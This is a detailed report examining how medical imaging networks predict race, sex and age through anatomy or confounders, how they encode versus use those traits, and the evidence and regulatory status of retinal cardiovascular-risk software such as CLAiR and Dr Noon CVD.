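The strangest results came from networks that the team trained and tested on filtered images. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad ones that span the chest to narrow ones a few pixels wide. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps the narrow ones, which leaves only edges and texture.

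Low-pass filtering reduced accuracy sharply only when the images were visibly very blurred. After strong high-pass filtering, the networks still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. The networks can therefore predict race without recognisable anatomy, but the remaining texture could come from the patient's tissue or from the detector and its software, since both produce fine patterns.

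At the other extreme, networks did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Sixteen grey squares can still reveal the patient's build, how they stood and the exposure, so this result also doesn't show whether the networks relied on the body or the equipment.

The networks did much worse on blurred and noisy test images, but the team had not retrained them on such images. A network trained only on sharp images may fail on blurred ones even if the blurred ones contain plenty of information. Researchers can test whether the information is still there by retraining the network on the altered images. Testing an unchanged network shows whether it can work without what was removed.

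The researchers also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Banerjee and colleagues report AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing white patients from all others, whichever square they blanked out, so a marker in one corner cannot be the only cue. Networks given only one square reached 0.87 to 0.88 along the top of the image, 0.81 to 0.82 across the middle and 0.60 at the centre of the bottom row. According to the journal article, performance from one ninth of the image was in most cases "almost identical" to performance from the whole, but that is true only of the top row.

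Networks trained on images from only one type of equipment or one hospital location also predicted race well, so differences between scanners or sites can't fully explain the result. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the networks don't depend on local peculiarities in how hospitals take images, and add that patients in Boston and at Stanford were "presumably" imaged the same way regardless of race.

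### Acquisition settings as a rival explanation

The Boston records contradict that presumption. As the collarbone example showed, the front-to-back view was more common for white patients than for Black patients, and Lang and colleagues found that it was least common for Hispanic patients, at 66.1%. But even for telling white patients from Hispanic patients, the view alone would give an AUC of only 0.55, so it explains very little of the networks' accuracy.

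A 2024 reply by Lotter placed more emphasis on how hospitals take the images. As *RadDiff* (2026) summarises it, technical factors make X-rays from some racial groups look less abnormal, and models then miss disease in those patients. Lotfinia and colleagues add that Lotter reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

This can work because the front-to-back view is typical of sicker patients, so a model may learn to give such images higher scores. With one threshold for all images, a group with fewer of them gets fewer positive calls and more missed diagnoses. Using a separate threshold for each view removes this difference without retraining the model or recording patients' race. Lotter's result is good evidence that the view contributes to unequal errors, but much weaker evidence about the source of an AUC of 0.97 for race, because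 a cue can shift many diagnoses slightly and still be nearly useless for telling two groups apart.

*RadDiff* makes the stronger claim that "non-biological confounders" largely drive predictions of race. Its researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from white, Asian and Black patients. They then used software to describe in words how X-rays of white and Asian patients differ. Such descriptions can suggest confounders nobody had considered. To justify "largely", though, the team would have to remove the described differences and measure how far the AUC falls.

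Tignanelli, Chakraborty and colleagues investigated whether the information about race in an X-ray lies in its grey levels rather than its physical structures. One way to test this is to give a model only the number of pixels of each shade, without their positions, so that it can't see any anatomy. A model that still predicted race could be using differences in exposure and processing, or denser bone, which adds bright pixels wherever it is. Gichoya's team found that average pixel values predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.50), but two images with the same average can have very different numbers of pixels of each shade.

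*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including those from other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well, and the researchers attribute them to the networks using known confounders as shortcuts. These results fit what cardiologists know. The heart changes with age and differs between men and women, but standard heart measurements hardly vary by race.

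Predictions of race from X-rays did transfer between collections, so a purely local shortcut is unlikely. However, all three collections came from American teaching hospitals. Race in the United States is associated with insurance, income and how sick people are when they reach hospital, so a technical cue could be much the same in all three. A test in a country where these associations differ would be more informative than another American one.

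### Beer and refried beans

Researchers can test for confounders, without trying to remove them all, by training a network to predict something that has no plausible sign in the image. If the network succeeds, it must be using indirect cues. Hill, Koback and Schilling did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, their networks could predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans.

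The researchers traced the predictions to confounders such as markers of the clinical site and differences in X-ray equipment. Networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Bean-eating may vary by region, so a network that recognises the clinic has some information about diet. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful, because a network prevented from using one would learn another it had previously ignored.

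Dartmouth Health describes the accuracy as surprising but gives no AUCs, so it is unclear how much doubt the result casts on other models. An AUC slightly above 0.5 would be a reason to question other weak predictions, such as those of insomnia or cholesterol from a retinal photograph, but it would cast little doubt on a model with an AUC of 0.97.

A model can also predict a trait indirectly from anatomy, not just from traces of the equipment. Men tend to drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a network could predict beer-drinking partly from anatomical signs of sex. The hospital's headline says that knees don't show whether you drink beer, which is true in the sense that beer leaves no mark on them, but knees may still show traits that are associated with drinking beer.

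### When a disease model encodes race, age or sex

A model that detects disease can also use race, age or sex as a shortcut, even though nobody trained it to predict them. Heart enlargement is more common in older people, for instance, so a model might raise its score for anyone who looks older on an X-ray. It would then tend to give false alarms in healthy older patients and miss the condition in younger ones.

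To test whether a disease model's internal features contain information about race, researchers usually freeze the trained model, remove its last layer and train a new one to predict race from those features. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The journal version of the study leaves this experiment out.

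Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues did the same for more diseases and kinds of image in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They used four tasks on chest X-rays, one on skin images and one on detecting retinopathy in retinal photographs. The models' features contained considerable information about demographic traits across tasks and types of image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a chest X-ray foundation model with three radiologists on 480 images, and reported that the model's features revealed more about age, sex and race than the radiologists could see.

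All of these experiments show that a model encodes a trait, meaning that someone could predict the trait from its features. They do not show that the model uses the trait for its diagnoses. The difference is easiest to see in the last step of a typical network, a weighted sum of its features h:

disease score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose h₁ measures fluid in the lungs and h₂ differs between racial groups. A new classifier can predict race from h₂ whether or not the disease score depends on h₂. If the score is 3h₁ + 0 × h₂, the racial difference in h₂ has no effect on the diagnosis. If it is 3h₁ + 0.5h₂, two patients with the same amount of fluid whose h₂ values differ by 2 get scores that differ by 1.

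Gichoya and colleagues blur this distinction in their conclusion. They write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but also that their study did not establish any new difference in performance between racial groups. They base the first claim on earlier reports of such differences, which could have other causes.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) looked for better ways to test whether a model uses race. In one test, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were comparable in age and in how common each disease was. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced some of the differences in error rates. Those differences were therefore partly due to the mix of ages and diseases in each group, which can cause them even if the model doesn't use race.

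In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker's group examined 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients. They reduced a foundation model's features to a few main directions and compared the distribution of values along each direction between groups. They found a difference in ten of the 12 comparisons by sex and race. This is still mostly evidence that the features encode sex and race, but a difference is more worrying along a direction that also separates sick from healthy patients, because a diagnosis is likely to depend on that direction.

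A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes a trait and see whether its errors change too. Brown and colleagues call this shortcut testing in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They give the disease model a second output for the trait, then compare how strongly different models encode the trait with how fair they are. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the model is probably using the trait. Removing the encoding is unlikely to help if unfairness stays the same.

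*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) gives an example of the second outcome. The researchers trained models on Boston X-rays and tested them at Stanford:

| Preparation of the X-ray | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap between racial groups in disease AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped around the lungs | 0.593 | similar to none | 0.068 |
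| Everything but the lungs removed | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Removing everything outside the lungs reduced the information about race most, but the gap between the groups did not shrink and diagnoses got worse. Cropping led to a smaller gap and better diagnoses than this did. With only three versions, the differences in the gap could be due to chance.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between encoding a patient trait and using it to score disease. One way to test for use is residualization, which subtracts from each feature the part that a linear formula can predict from the trait. If the disease scores hardly change, the final weighted sum made little use of that part. Removing the linear part isn't enough to erase the trait, though, because a more complicated classifier may still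 find it in combinations of features.

### Equal ranking and unequal errors

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that their models more often labelled sick patients as healthy if the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Such errors are especially harmful because a patient wrongly labelled as healthy gets no treatment.

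A model can miss more diagnoses in one group than in another even when it ranks patients equally well within each. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy people average 0 and sick people 2. In group B, everyone scores 0.5 lower. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. With a shared threshold of 1, the model misses 16% of sick people in group A and 31% in group B. It gives false alarms to 16% of healthy people in group A and 7% in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates.

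Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray models from nine image networks, covering 13 findings, and tested them for racial differences at two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC within either hospital, but many had significant differences in false positive rate. This was true of 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed diagnoses.

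The same pattern appeared when the features came from a network with random weights, so these differences can arise even when the network has not learned from training to recognise race. AUC did not differ significantly between groups, but the groups may still differ, since the combined test data included only 552 Hispanic and 1,407 Asian patients. Still, the results suggest that hospitals should check their thresholds before paying for a new model.

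The link between encoding and unfairness is less clear. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographic traits also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Using these traits as shortcuts would explain this pattern, but a model with richer features might also pick up more of every confounder. Yang's team also found, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's fairness test any more than on the developer's accuracy test.

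### Which of these tests retinal studies have used

Studies of sex prediction from retinal images have used several of the tests that Gichoya's team applied to race prediction, but none combines them to the same extent.

| Stress test | Result for sex from retinal photographs |
|---|---|
| New clinic | Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% (Korot and colleagues) |
| Men and women matched for age, ethnicity and disease | AUC of 0.75 in a small dataset (Delavari and colleagues, 2025) |
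| Poor image quality | 77.0% accuracy on rejected photographs (Korot and colleagues) |
| Part of the retina only | AUC of 0.69 without the optic disc (Betzler and colleagues) |
| Colour differences mostly removed | 82.9% accuracy (Dieck and colleagues) |

Camera make is unlikely to explain Google's 0.97 for predicting sex in UK Biobank, because the cohort used Topcon cameras. Differences in the mix of men and women between centres are also an unlikely explanation, because the imbalance would have to be very large. Non-retinal cues that come from the person, such as eye make-up or the way someone sits at the camera, are more plausible. The panel suspected that short-sightedness played a part in the choroid result, which would be a different problem. A longer eye is real anatomy, but its association with sex may not hold in other populations.

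Age prediction is more exposed to such cues. Cataracts can blur older people's photographs, and smaller pupils tend to make them darker. A network that uses this darkness to predict age may make larger errors on another camera that copes better with small pupils. This is one possible reason why retinal age has transferred so poorly to some outside groups.

Two other checks could test whether technical differences between photographs explain the scores for sex. Researchers could train the same network to predict the centre, individual camera and date of each photograph, to find out how much technical information the images contain. They could then compare men and women photographed at the same centre, on the same machine and in the same month. If the AUC stayed near 0.97, that would rule out most technical explanations. It would also be worth training a retinal network to predict a recorded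 habit with no plausible effect on the eye, similar to the refried beans test, to see what AUC it can reach through confounders alone.

Covering parts of an image does not always reveal whether a disease-detection model relies on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) describes such tests on chest X-rays and on fundus photographs of people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The AUCs of the X-ray models showed that they relied on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The AUCs of the glaucoma models showed no sign of a shortcut, but the paper warns that a model may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there, such as a sign of age in the optic disc.

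Whether a model should use age or sex depends on its purpose. A retinopathy model should give two patients with the same lesions the same grade, even if one is 40 and the other is 70. A model that predicts heart disease risk from retinal scans has good reason to use age, because older people are at higher risk. But age can be counted twice if a doctor sees a high score from the model and raises the estimate from a risk formula that already includes age. The patient may then get treatment for a risk that the formula had already taken into account.

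## Clinical evaluations and regulatory clearance

Software that estimates heart disease risk from retinal photographs has reached clinics and regulators through two companies. Toku, founded in Auckland, tested its CLAiR software on American patients and presented the results in March 2026. Mediwhale, in Seoul, sells a similar product called Dr Noon CVD. Korean hospitals have used it for several years, and in November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it.

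### CLAiR in 874 American patients

The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) describes the trial, in which Toku enrolled 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten eye care and primary care sites. None took cholesterol-lowering drugs or had known atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in the arteries. Half were women, 19% were Black and 26% were Hispanic.

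At one visit, staff photographed each person's retinas and collected the data needed to calculate the standard American cardiovascular risk score. This score, the pooled cohort equation, estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. Doctors commonly consider a statin when that risk is 7.5% or more.

The formula put 26% of the participants above the threshold. CLAiR flagged 91.1% of these people (its sensitivity) and left 86.2% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Only about 227 people were above the threshold, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is roughly 87% to 95%.

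The trial was prospective, meaning the researchers planned it before recruiting patients. Most studies in this field reuse old photographs, and *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification of vascular and neurodegenerative diseases* mentions the lack of prospective validation as a common weakness. A prospective trial also tests practical matters such as image quality. CLAiR could use 94% of the images and returned a result in about 30 seconds.

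The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *CLAiR Pivotal Study*, mentions only two camera models, though the college takes the 94% as evidence that the approach works well across cameras in different clinics. The trial also excluded people with severe short-sightedness that has damaged the eye and anyone a specialist has treated for retinal disease. Eye clinics see many such patients, and the trial didn't test how well CLAiR works for them. Toku funded the study, and its lead author, the cardiologist Michael McConnell, is the company's chief health officer.

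### A formula as the yardstick

The researchers compared CLAiR's results with the formula's, not with later heart attacks. If the formula gave a woman a risk of 6%, CLAiR flagged her, and she had a heart attack three years later, the trial would still count her as a false alarm. A perfect result would mean only that CLAiR matched the formula every time, so the trial could not show that a photograph predicts heart disease better than the formula does. It can show whether a photograph can replace a blood test and a blood pressure cuff, which would be useful for people who rarely see a doctor.

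Even that depends on what else the software receives. An earlier paper by Toku staff and consultants sets out how CLAiR works. Vaghefi, Squirrell and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep-learning model*, trained it on 35,570 people from UK Biobank and tested it on 8,606 others. It has three stages:

1. Some networks check the quality of the photograph, whether it shows the left or right eye, and whether it is centred on the fovea.
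2. Another 45 networks, in nine groups of five, estimate systolic blood pressure, HbA1c, a cholesterol measure, smoking and five signs of eye disease.
3. A small network combines these estimates with the patient's actual age, sex and race to predict the score that the formula would give.

The inputs to the last stage are therefore named health measures, such as blood pressure. A doctor could in principle see that the software had estimated a patient's blood pressure at 150, even though nobody can say which property of the photograph led to that number. But Google's and Prenner's results suggest that some of these estimates, especially those of HbA1c, are poor.

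The college's account describes CLAiR as analysing blood vessels and does not mention that it receives age, sex or race. The registry entry says that it uses photographs and "limited demographic data". Neither source says whether the trial used the 2024 version.

### How well age and sex would have done

The formula uses age and sex, so a model given both already has much of the information it needs before it receives a photograph. To measure what the photograph added, Vaghefi and colleagues ran their model again without it. The table lists their results alongside those of two simple rules, calculated for this report from the counts in their paper.

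| Who is flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen by the full model | 84% | 90% |
| People chosen by the model without the photograph | 70% | 88% |
| Every man | 89% | 67% |
| Every man over 60 | 69% or more | about 97% |

In the test group, 2,041 people were above the threshold. Of these, 1,824 were men and 1,624 were over 60, so at least 1,824 + 1,624 − 2,041 = 1,407 were men over 60. A rule that flags every man over 60 would therefore find at least 69% of the people above the threshold. The paper does not give the total number of men over 60, but if men and women had similar ages, there were about 1,620. At most 213 of them would then be below the threshold, about 3% of the 6,565 people below it, so the rule's specificity would be at least about 97%.

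Flagging every man over 60 finds about as many people as the model does without the photograph, with roughly a quarter of the false alarms. A well-trained model with access to age, sex and race should do at least as well as that rule. The model probably did worse because the researchers reran it without retraining it, and a network that has learned to rely on a photograph may work badly without one. If so, the rise in sensitivity from 70% to 84% exaggerates what the photograph adds.

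The full model misses fewer people than the rule, 331 compared with up to 634, but it raises 642 false alarms compared with about 213, so it makes slightly more errors in total. A screening programme might still prefer the model, since missing someone at risk is worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. However, the programme could also find more people without a camera by lowering the rule's age limit for men and including older women.

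The photograph probably adds something, because the formula uses blood pressure and smoking, and networks can partly estimate both from it. The published figures don't show how much it adds. Toku recorded the age and sex of all 874 people in its trial, so it could easily report how well a model using only age and sex would have done, but the college's account includes no such comparison.

### Later heart attacks and strokes in UK Biobank

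Unlike the 2026 trial, the 2024 paper also includes a comparison with real events. Among the 8,606 people in the test group, 299 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease.

| | People flagged | Events among them | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2,041 | 153 | 7.5% |
| CLAiR | 2,352 | 176 | 7.5% |

CLAiR flagged 59% of the people who later had an event, compared with 51% for the formula. But it also flagged 311 more people than the formula did, and the 23 additional events amount to 7.4% of that number, about the same rate as for everyone else it flagged. One would expect this result from a similar test with a slightly lower threshold.

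Vaghefi and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two methods as identical because both have a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. In this group, 3.5% of people had an event. Giving everyone a risk of 3.5% would produce a Brier score of 0.034, or 0.067 under an older definition that adds the squared gaps for both outcomes. Neither method did better than this guess, so their equal scores are weak evidence that they predict equally well. The event rates are more informative, and suggest that CLAiR separates higher-risk from lower-risk people about as well as the formula does, in a cohort where the formula misses half of the events.

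### A correction for people with diabetes

The researchers tested CLAiR externally on EyePACS photographs of 8,969 Americans, nearly all of whom had diabetes. The AUC was 0.90, as high as in UK Biobank, but sensitivity fell to 52%. The formula adds risk for diabetes, and CLAiR was trained on a population in which only 5% had the disease. Its scores ranked the patients well but were too low, which reduced sensitivity but not the AUC.

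After seeing this result, the team fitted a correction, which it adds to CLAiR's score whenever it is above zero:

correction = −10.4 + 0.356 × age − 4.54 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) − 0.541 × CLAiR's score

With the correction, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell from 95% to 72%. However, a 60-year-old man whose photograph gets the lowest possible score, 0%, receives a correction of −10.4 + 21.4 = 10.9 points (calculated before rounding), so his final risk is 10.9% and the software flags him. By the same arithmetic, among patients with diabetes, it flags every man aged 51 or over and every woman aged 64 or over, whatever the photograph shows. The average age in this dataset was 56, so for a large share of these patients the photograph did not affect whether they were flagged, and the 94% sensitivity is mostly due to age and sex.

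The researchers developed the correction on the same collection of patients in which they report that it works, so it still needs to be tested on patients from elsewhere.

### What a positive result means for a patient

Sensitivity and specificity describe people whose status is already known. A patient who has just received a positive result needs the reverse: how likely it is that someone with a positive result is above the threshold. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common high risk is in the group:

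positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies CLAiR's trial results to 1,000 people, first with the trial's own prevalence and then with a lower one.

| Share above the threshold | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 237 | 102 | 23 | 70% |
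| 10% | 91 | 124 | 9 | 42% |

In a group like the trial's, about seven in ten flagged people are above the threshold. In a group where only one in ten people is above it, most positive results are wrong.

The second row is probably too favourable, because it assumes that CLAiR works equally well in both groups. Low-prevalence groups tend to be younger. In the 2024 test, only 8% of people aged 60 or under were above the threshold, and its AUC among them was 0.72, compared with 0.84 in older people.

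Being above the threshold is also not a disease, and more than nine in ten of the people CLAiR flagged in UK Biobank had no event during follow-up. McConnell says the software would not replace a standard risk evaluation but might lead more people to get one. A false alarm would then usually lead to a blood test and a visit to the doctor. The 23 people missed in every 1,000 might fare worse if they took a negative result as a reason not to see a doctor.

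### Dr Noon CVD in Korean hospitals

Dr Noon CVD reached patients before anyone had measured its effect on their health. Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved the product in August 2022, according to Lee's *Looking into the Eye Reveals Heart Disease*. In April 2023, Korea allowed its use as a new technology while postponing the formal evaluation, according to Asia Economy's *Mediwhale 'Doctor Noon'... Selected as a New Medical Technology with Evaluation Postponed*. Such an evaluation covers safety, effectiveness, cost, and social and ethical effects.

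Use then grew quickly. BioSpectrum Asia's *Korean startup Mediwhale secures 12 m to enhance cardiovascular and metabolic disease management* reports over 7,200 cases at 57 institutions by August 2024. In May 2026 the newspaper Money Today reported 208 institutions in Korea and 49 abroad. At Severance Hospital in Seoul, which adopted the software in January 2024, monthly tests rose from about 100 to as many as 500.

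Kim Hye-kyung, an endocrinologist at Severance, told the paper that Dr Noon CVD reaches 90% of the accuracy of a heart CT scan. She gave no data, and the figure is hard to interpret. If the scan had an AUC of 0.80, 90% of its accuracy could mean an AUC of 0.72, or 0.77 if one counts only the part above chance (0.5). She also recommended the test for people who can't have a CT scan, including pregnant women, but CLAiR's makers advise against using their own software in pregnancy.

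The product grew out of a method Rim and colleagues published in 2021, which uses retinal photographs to predict the coronary artery calcium score from a CT scan and then sorts people by risk. BioSpectrum Asia repeats the company's claim that the software predicts cardiovascular risk as well as a calcium score does.

Equal accuracy would not make the two tests interchangeable for a patient. Suppose 20 people in a group will have a heart attack, and the scan and the photograph each identify 14 of them. The two sets of 14 may have as few as eight people in common. A doctor can also see deposits in the heart's own arteries on a CT scan, whereas a retinal photograph shows vessels in the eye, and the software has to infer the condition of the heart's arteries.

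Researchers have tested the software under the name Reti-CVD. *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)* (Tseng, Rim and colleagues, 2023) used data from UK Biobank. MedicalExpo's product page, *Disease risk management software Dr. Noon CVD*, lists two more papers, a comparison with existing risk scores and a "pivotal trial" based on the Korean CMERC-HI cohort. A pivotal trial is the main study a maker submits to a regulator, and the term does not imply that patients were randomly assigned to treatments.

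Studies of later events such as heart attacks are a better test than comparison with a risk formula, because the events are observed, not calculated. These studies still need to show what the photograph adds to age and sex. The UK Biobank paper was also not independent of the product, since its affiliations include Mediwhale and the university hospital system that Severance belongs to.

Inje University Ilsan Paik Hospital adopted the software in November 2026. Jang, a reporter for Sports Chosun, writes that doctors there treat its output as reference material and specialists make the final diagnosis. Specialists can't check the output by looking for a known sign in the same photograph, so they have to use other tests, such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

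### The American clearance

On 27 November 2026, Mediwhale (2026) announced the "first FDA 510(k) clearance" for its retinal software. "First" could mean the company's first clearance or the first for any product of this kind. In *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, the physician Yesil (2026) calls Dr Noon CVD the first retinal AI tool with US approval for predicting ten-year risk.

The type of clearance is more informative than the word "first". For a 510(k), a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can request De Novo authorisation. When the FDA grants this, it sets requirements for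 the new type of device, and later applicants can use the authorised device as a predicate.

In February 2026 Eyes On Eyecare (2026) expected Dr Noon CVD to need De Novo authorisation. It went through the 510(k) route instead, which implies that Mediwhale found a predicate. A product can therefore be the first to use retinal images without being the first with its intended use. The FDA normally publishes a summary of each 510(k) that gives the predicate, the exact intended use and the supporting tests. A hospital would need that summary to know, for example, whether the FDA had accepted agreement with a risk formula or required data on later events.

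Other companies also use ordinary scans to estimate the risk of future disease. In July 2026 Caristo Diagnostics (2026) announced De Novo authorisation for CaRi-Heart, which analyses the fat around the heart's arteries on CT scans and estimates the ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. DeepHealth received clearance in November for a tool that estimates risk from mammograms. Unlike the makers of the retinal products, Caristo names the property its software measures, a change in the fat that the company attributes to inflammation.

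CLAiR has a Breakthrough Device designation, which gives its maker, Toku, faster access to FDA reviewers but does not mean the FDA has found that the device works. Toku plans to use the trial of 874 people to support its application.

### What the rules require

American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so retinal risk tools need the FDA's permission whether or not they show the basis for their predictions. The maker has to submit evidence of how well the device performs its intended use and label it with instructions and limitations. FDA guidance encourages makers to describe how a model works and whom they tested it on, but no general rule requires them to identify the visual feature behind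 a prediction.

In the European Union, Dr Noon has been certified under the Medical Device Regulation since May 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Mediwale's DrNoon Approved as 'Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Medical Device' Under European CE MDR*. The regulation, which has applied since 2021, raised the requirements for clinical evidence, quality management and monitoring after sale. Software makers have to show that the output is linked to the medical condition, that the program processes its input correctly, and that the result is clinically useful in the intended patients. They do not generally need to run a randomised trial.

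The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices whose AI must be assessed by an outside body. Makers will have to document their training data, state the system's accuracy and known limitations, and give users enough information to interpret its output. The act also requires human oversight. These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

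The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring, which do not include medical devices as such. A maker could therefore meet the European requirements by explaining what a risk score means, how accurate it is and when not to use it, without knowing which property of the retina produced it.

### From accuracy to better health

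Regulators can clear a device on evidence of accuracy alone. Whether patients benefit is a further question, and the evidence for it comes in steps:

| Type of evidence | What researchers measure | Products with such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Accuracy on other people from the same dataset | CLAiR, Dr Noon CVD |
| Outside test | Accuracy on people from elsewhere | CLAiR, Dr Noon CVD |
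| Prospective accuracy | Accuracy on patients recruited for the purpose | CLAiR |
| Effect on treatment | Whether more people who need treatment receive it | Neither |
| Effect on health | Whether fewer people have heart attacks or strokes | Neither |

CLAiR is one step above Dr Noon CVD in this table, although Dr Noon CVD is more widely used and has the American clearance. Dr Noon CVD's thousands of hospital tests are evidence of accuracy only if someone compares the results with what happened to the patients. A higher step also doesn't make up for testing against a weak standard. CLAiR's prospective trial measured agreement with a formula, whereas a study of old photographs can check predictions against real heart attacks.

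Neither product appears to have been tested in a randomised trial. The CLAiR trial was observational. Everyone had the same tests, and nobody was assigned to receive or go without the software's result. Toku has since completed a second study, described in Tundra Space's *Precision Study of CLAiR AI Software*, which measured how consistent the output is across operators and imaging conditions. Consistency matters for patients near the threshold, but no doctor based a medical decision on the results in either study.

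Researchers could test whether the software helps by randomly assigning some eye clinics to use it and others to carry on as usual, then counting how many people in each group start a statin. A positive scan leads to treatment only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor confirms the risk, and the patient agrees to take the drug. According to the college's account, more work is needed on the first step.

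A trial that counted heart attacks and strokes would have to be very large. Suppose clinics scan 10,000 people like those in the CLAiR trial, and the software correctly flags about 2,370. If a third of them start a statin as a result, each has a ten-year risk of 10%, and the drug prevents a quarter of events, the software would prevent about 20 events in ten years. If people below the threshold have an average risk of 3%, roughly 480 events would have occurred without the software. A trial would need about 185,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 480 to 460.

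The effect on treatment is much easier to measure. In the same example, 790 of the 10,000 people start a statin because of the scan, and a trial with a few hundred people in each group could detect a difference of that size. The trial would be more useful with a third group of clinics that refer people by age and sex alone. If as many patients who needed treatment received it in this group as in the scan group, clinics would not need the scan for this purpose.

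## Arguments and experiments on whether trust needs an explanation

Korean hospitals use a retinal risk score that their specialists can't check against any known sign in the photograph. People disagree about whether good test results justify this. The dispute is partly philosophical, about what doctors need to know before they act, and partly empirical, because researchers can measure whether explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes, as they are supposed to.

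### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medical AI does not need to be explainable if its accuracy has been properly tested. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods.

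London's other examples are plausible explanations that harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed it didn't. Researchers expected large doses of vitamins to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them in one trial developed more cancer. He concludes that testing is a better guide than theory when the causes of a disease are poorly understood, and that preferring a simpler but less accurate model can lead to deaths.

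Blood vessels in the retina resemble those elsewhere in the body, so a heat map that highlights them seems to explain a prediction of heart disease, even if the network is mostly estimating the patient's age.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend much the same as London, but for a different reason. They argue that current explanation methods have failures that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they want developers to rely on rigorous internal and external validation, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical models. A reliable explanation method would remove much of their objection, but London would still put testing first.

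Babic and colleagues add that a poor explanation can be worse than none. They say explanations constructed after the fact give doctors "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. A doctor who believes she understands a model may check its output less carefully.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a drug or a placebo, then compare their health. If the groups are large and one does better, the drug very probably caused the difference, even if no one knows how it works. A study of a model's accuracy doesn't assign people to treatments, so it can show that people with high scores have more heart attacks, but not that treating people because of their scores prevents any.

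A neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct because hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. A model trained to predict heart attacks from retinal scans could have a similar flaw. If doctors had already treated the people with the most damaged vessels, the model would learn their risk after treatment and underestimate the danger to someone untreated.

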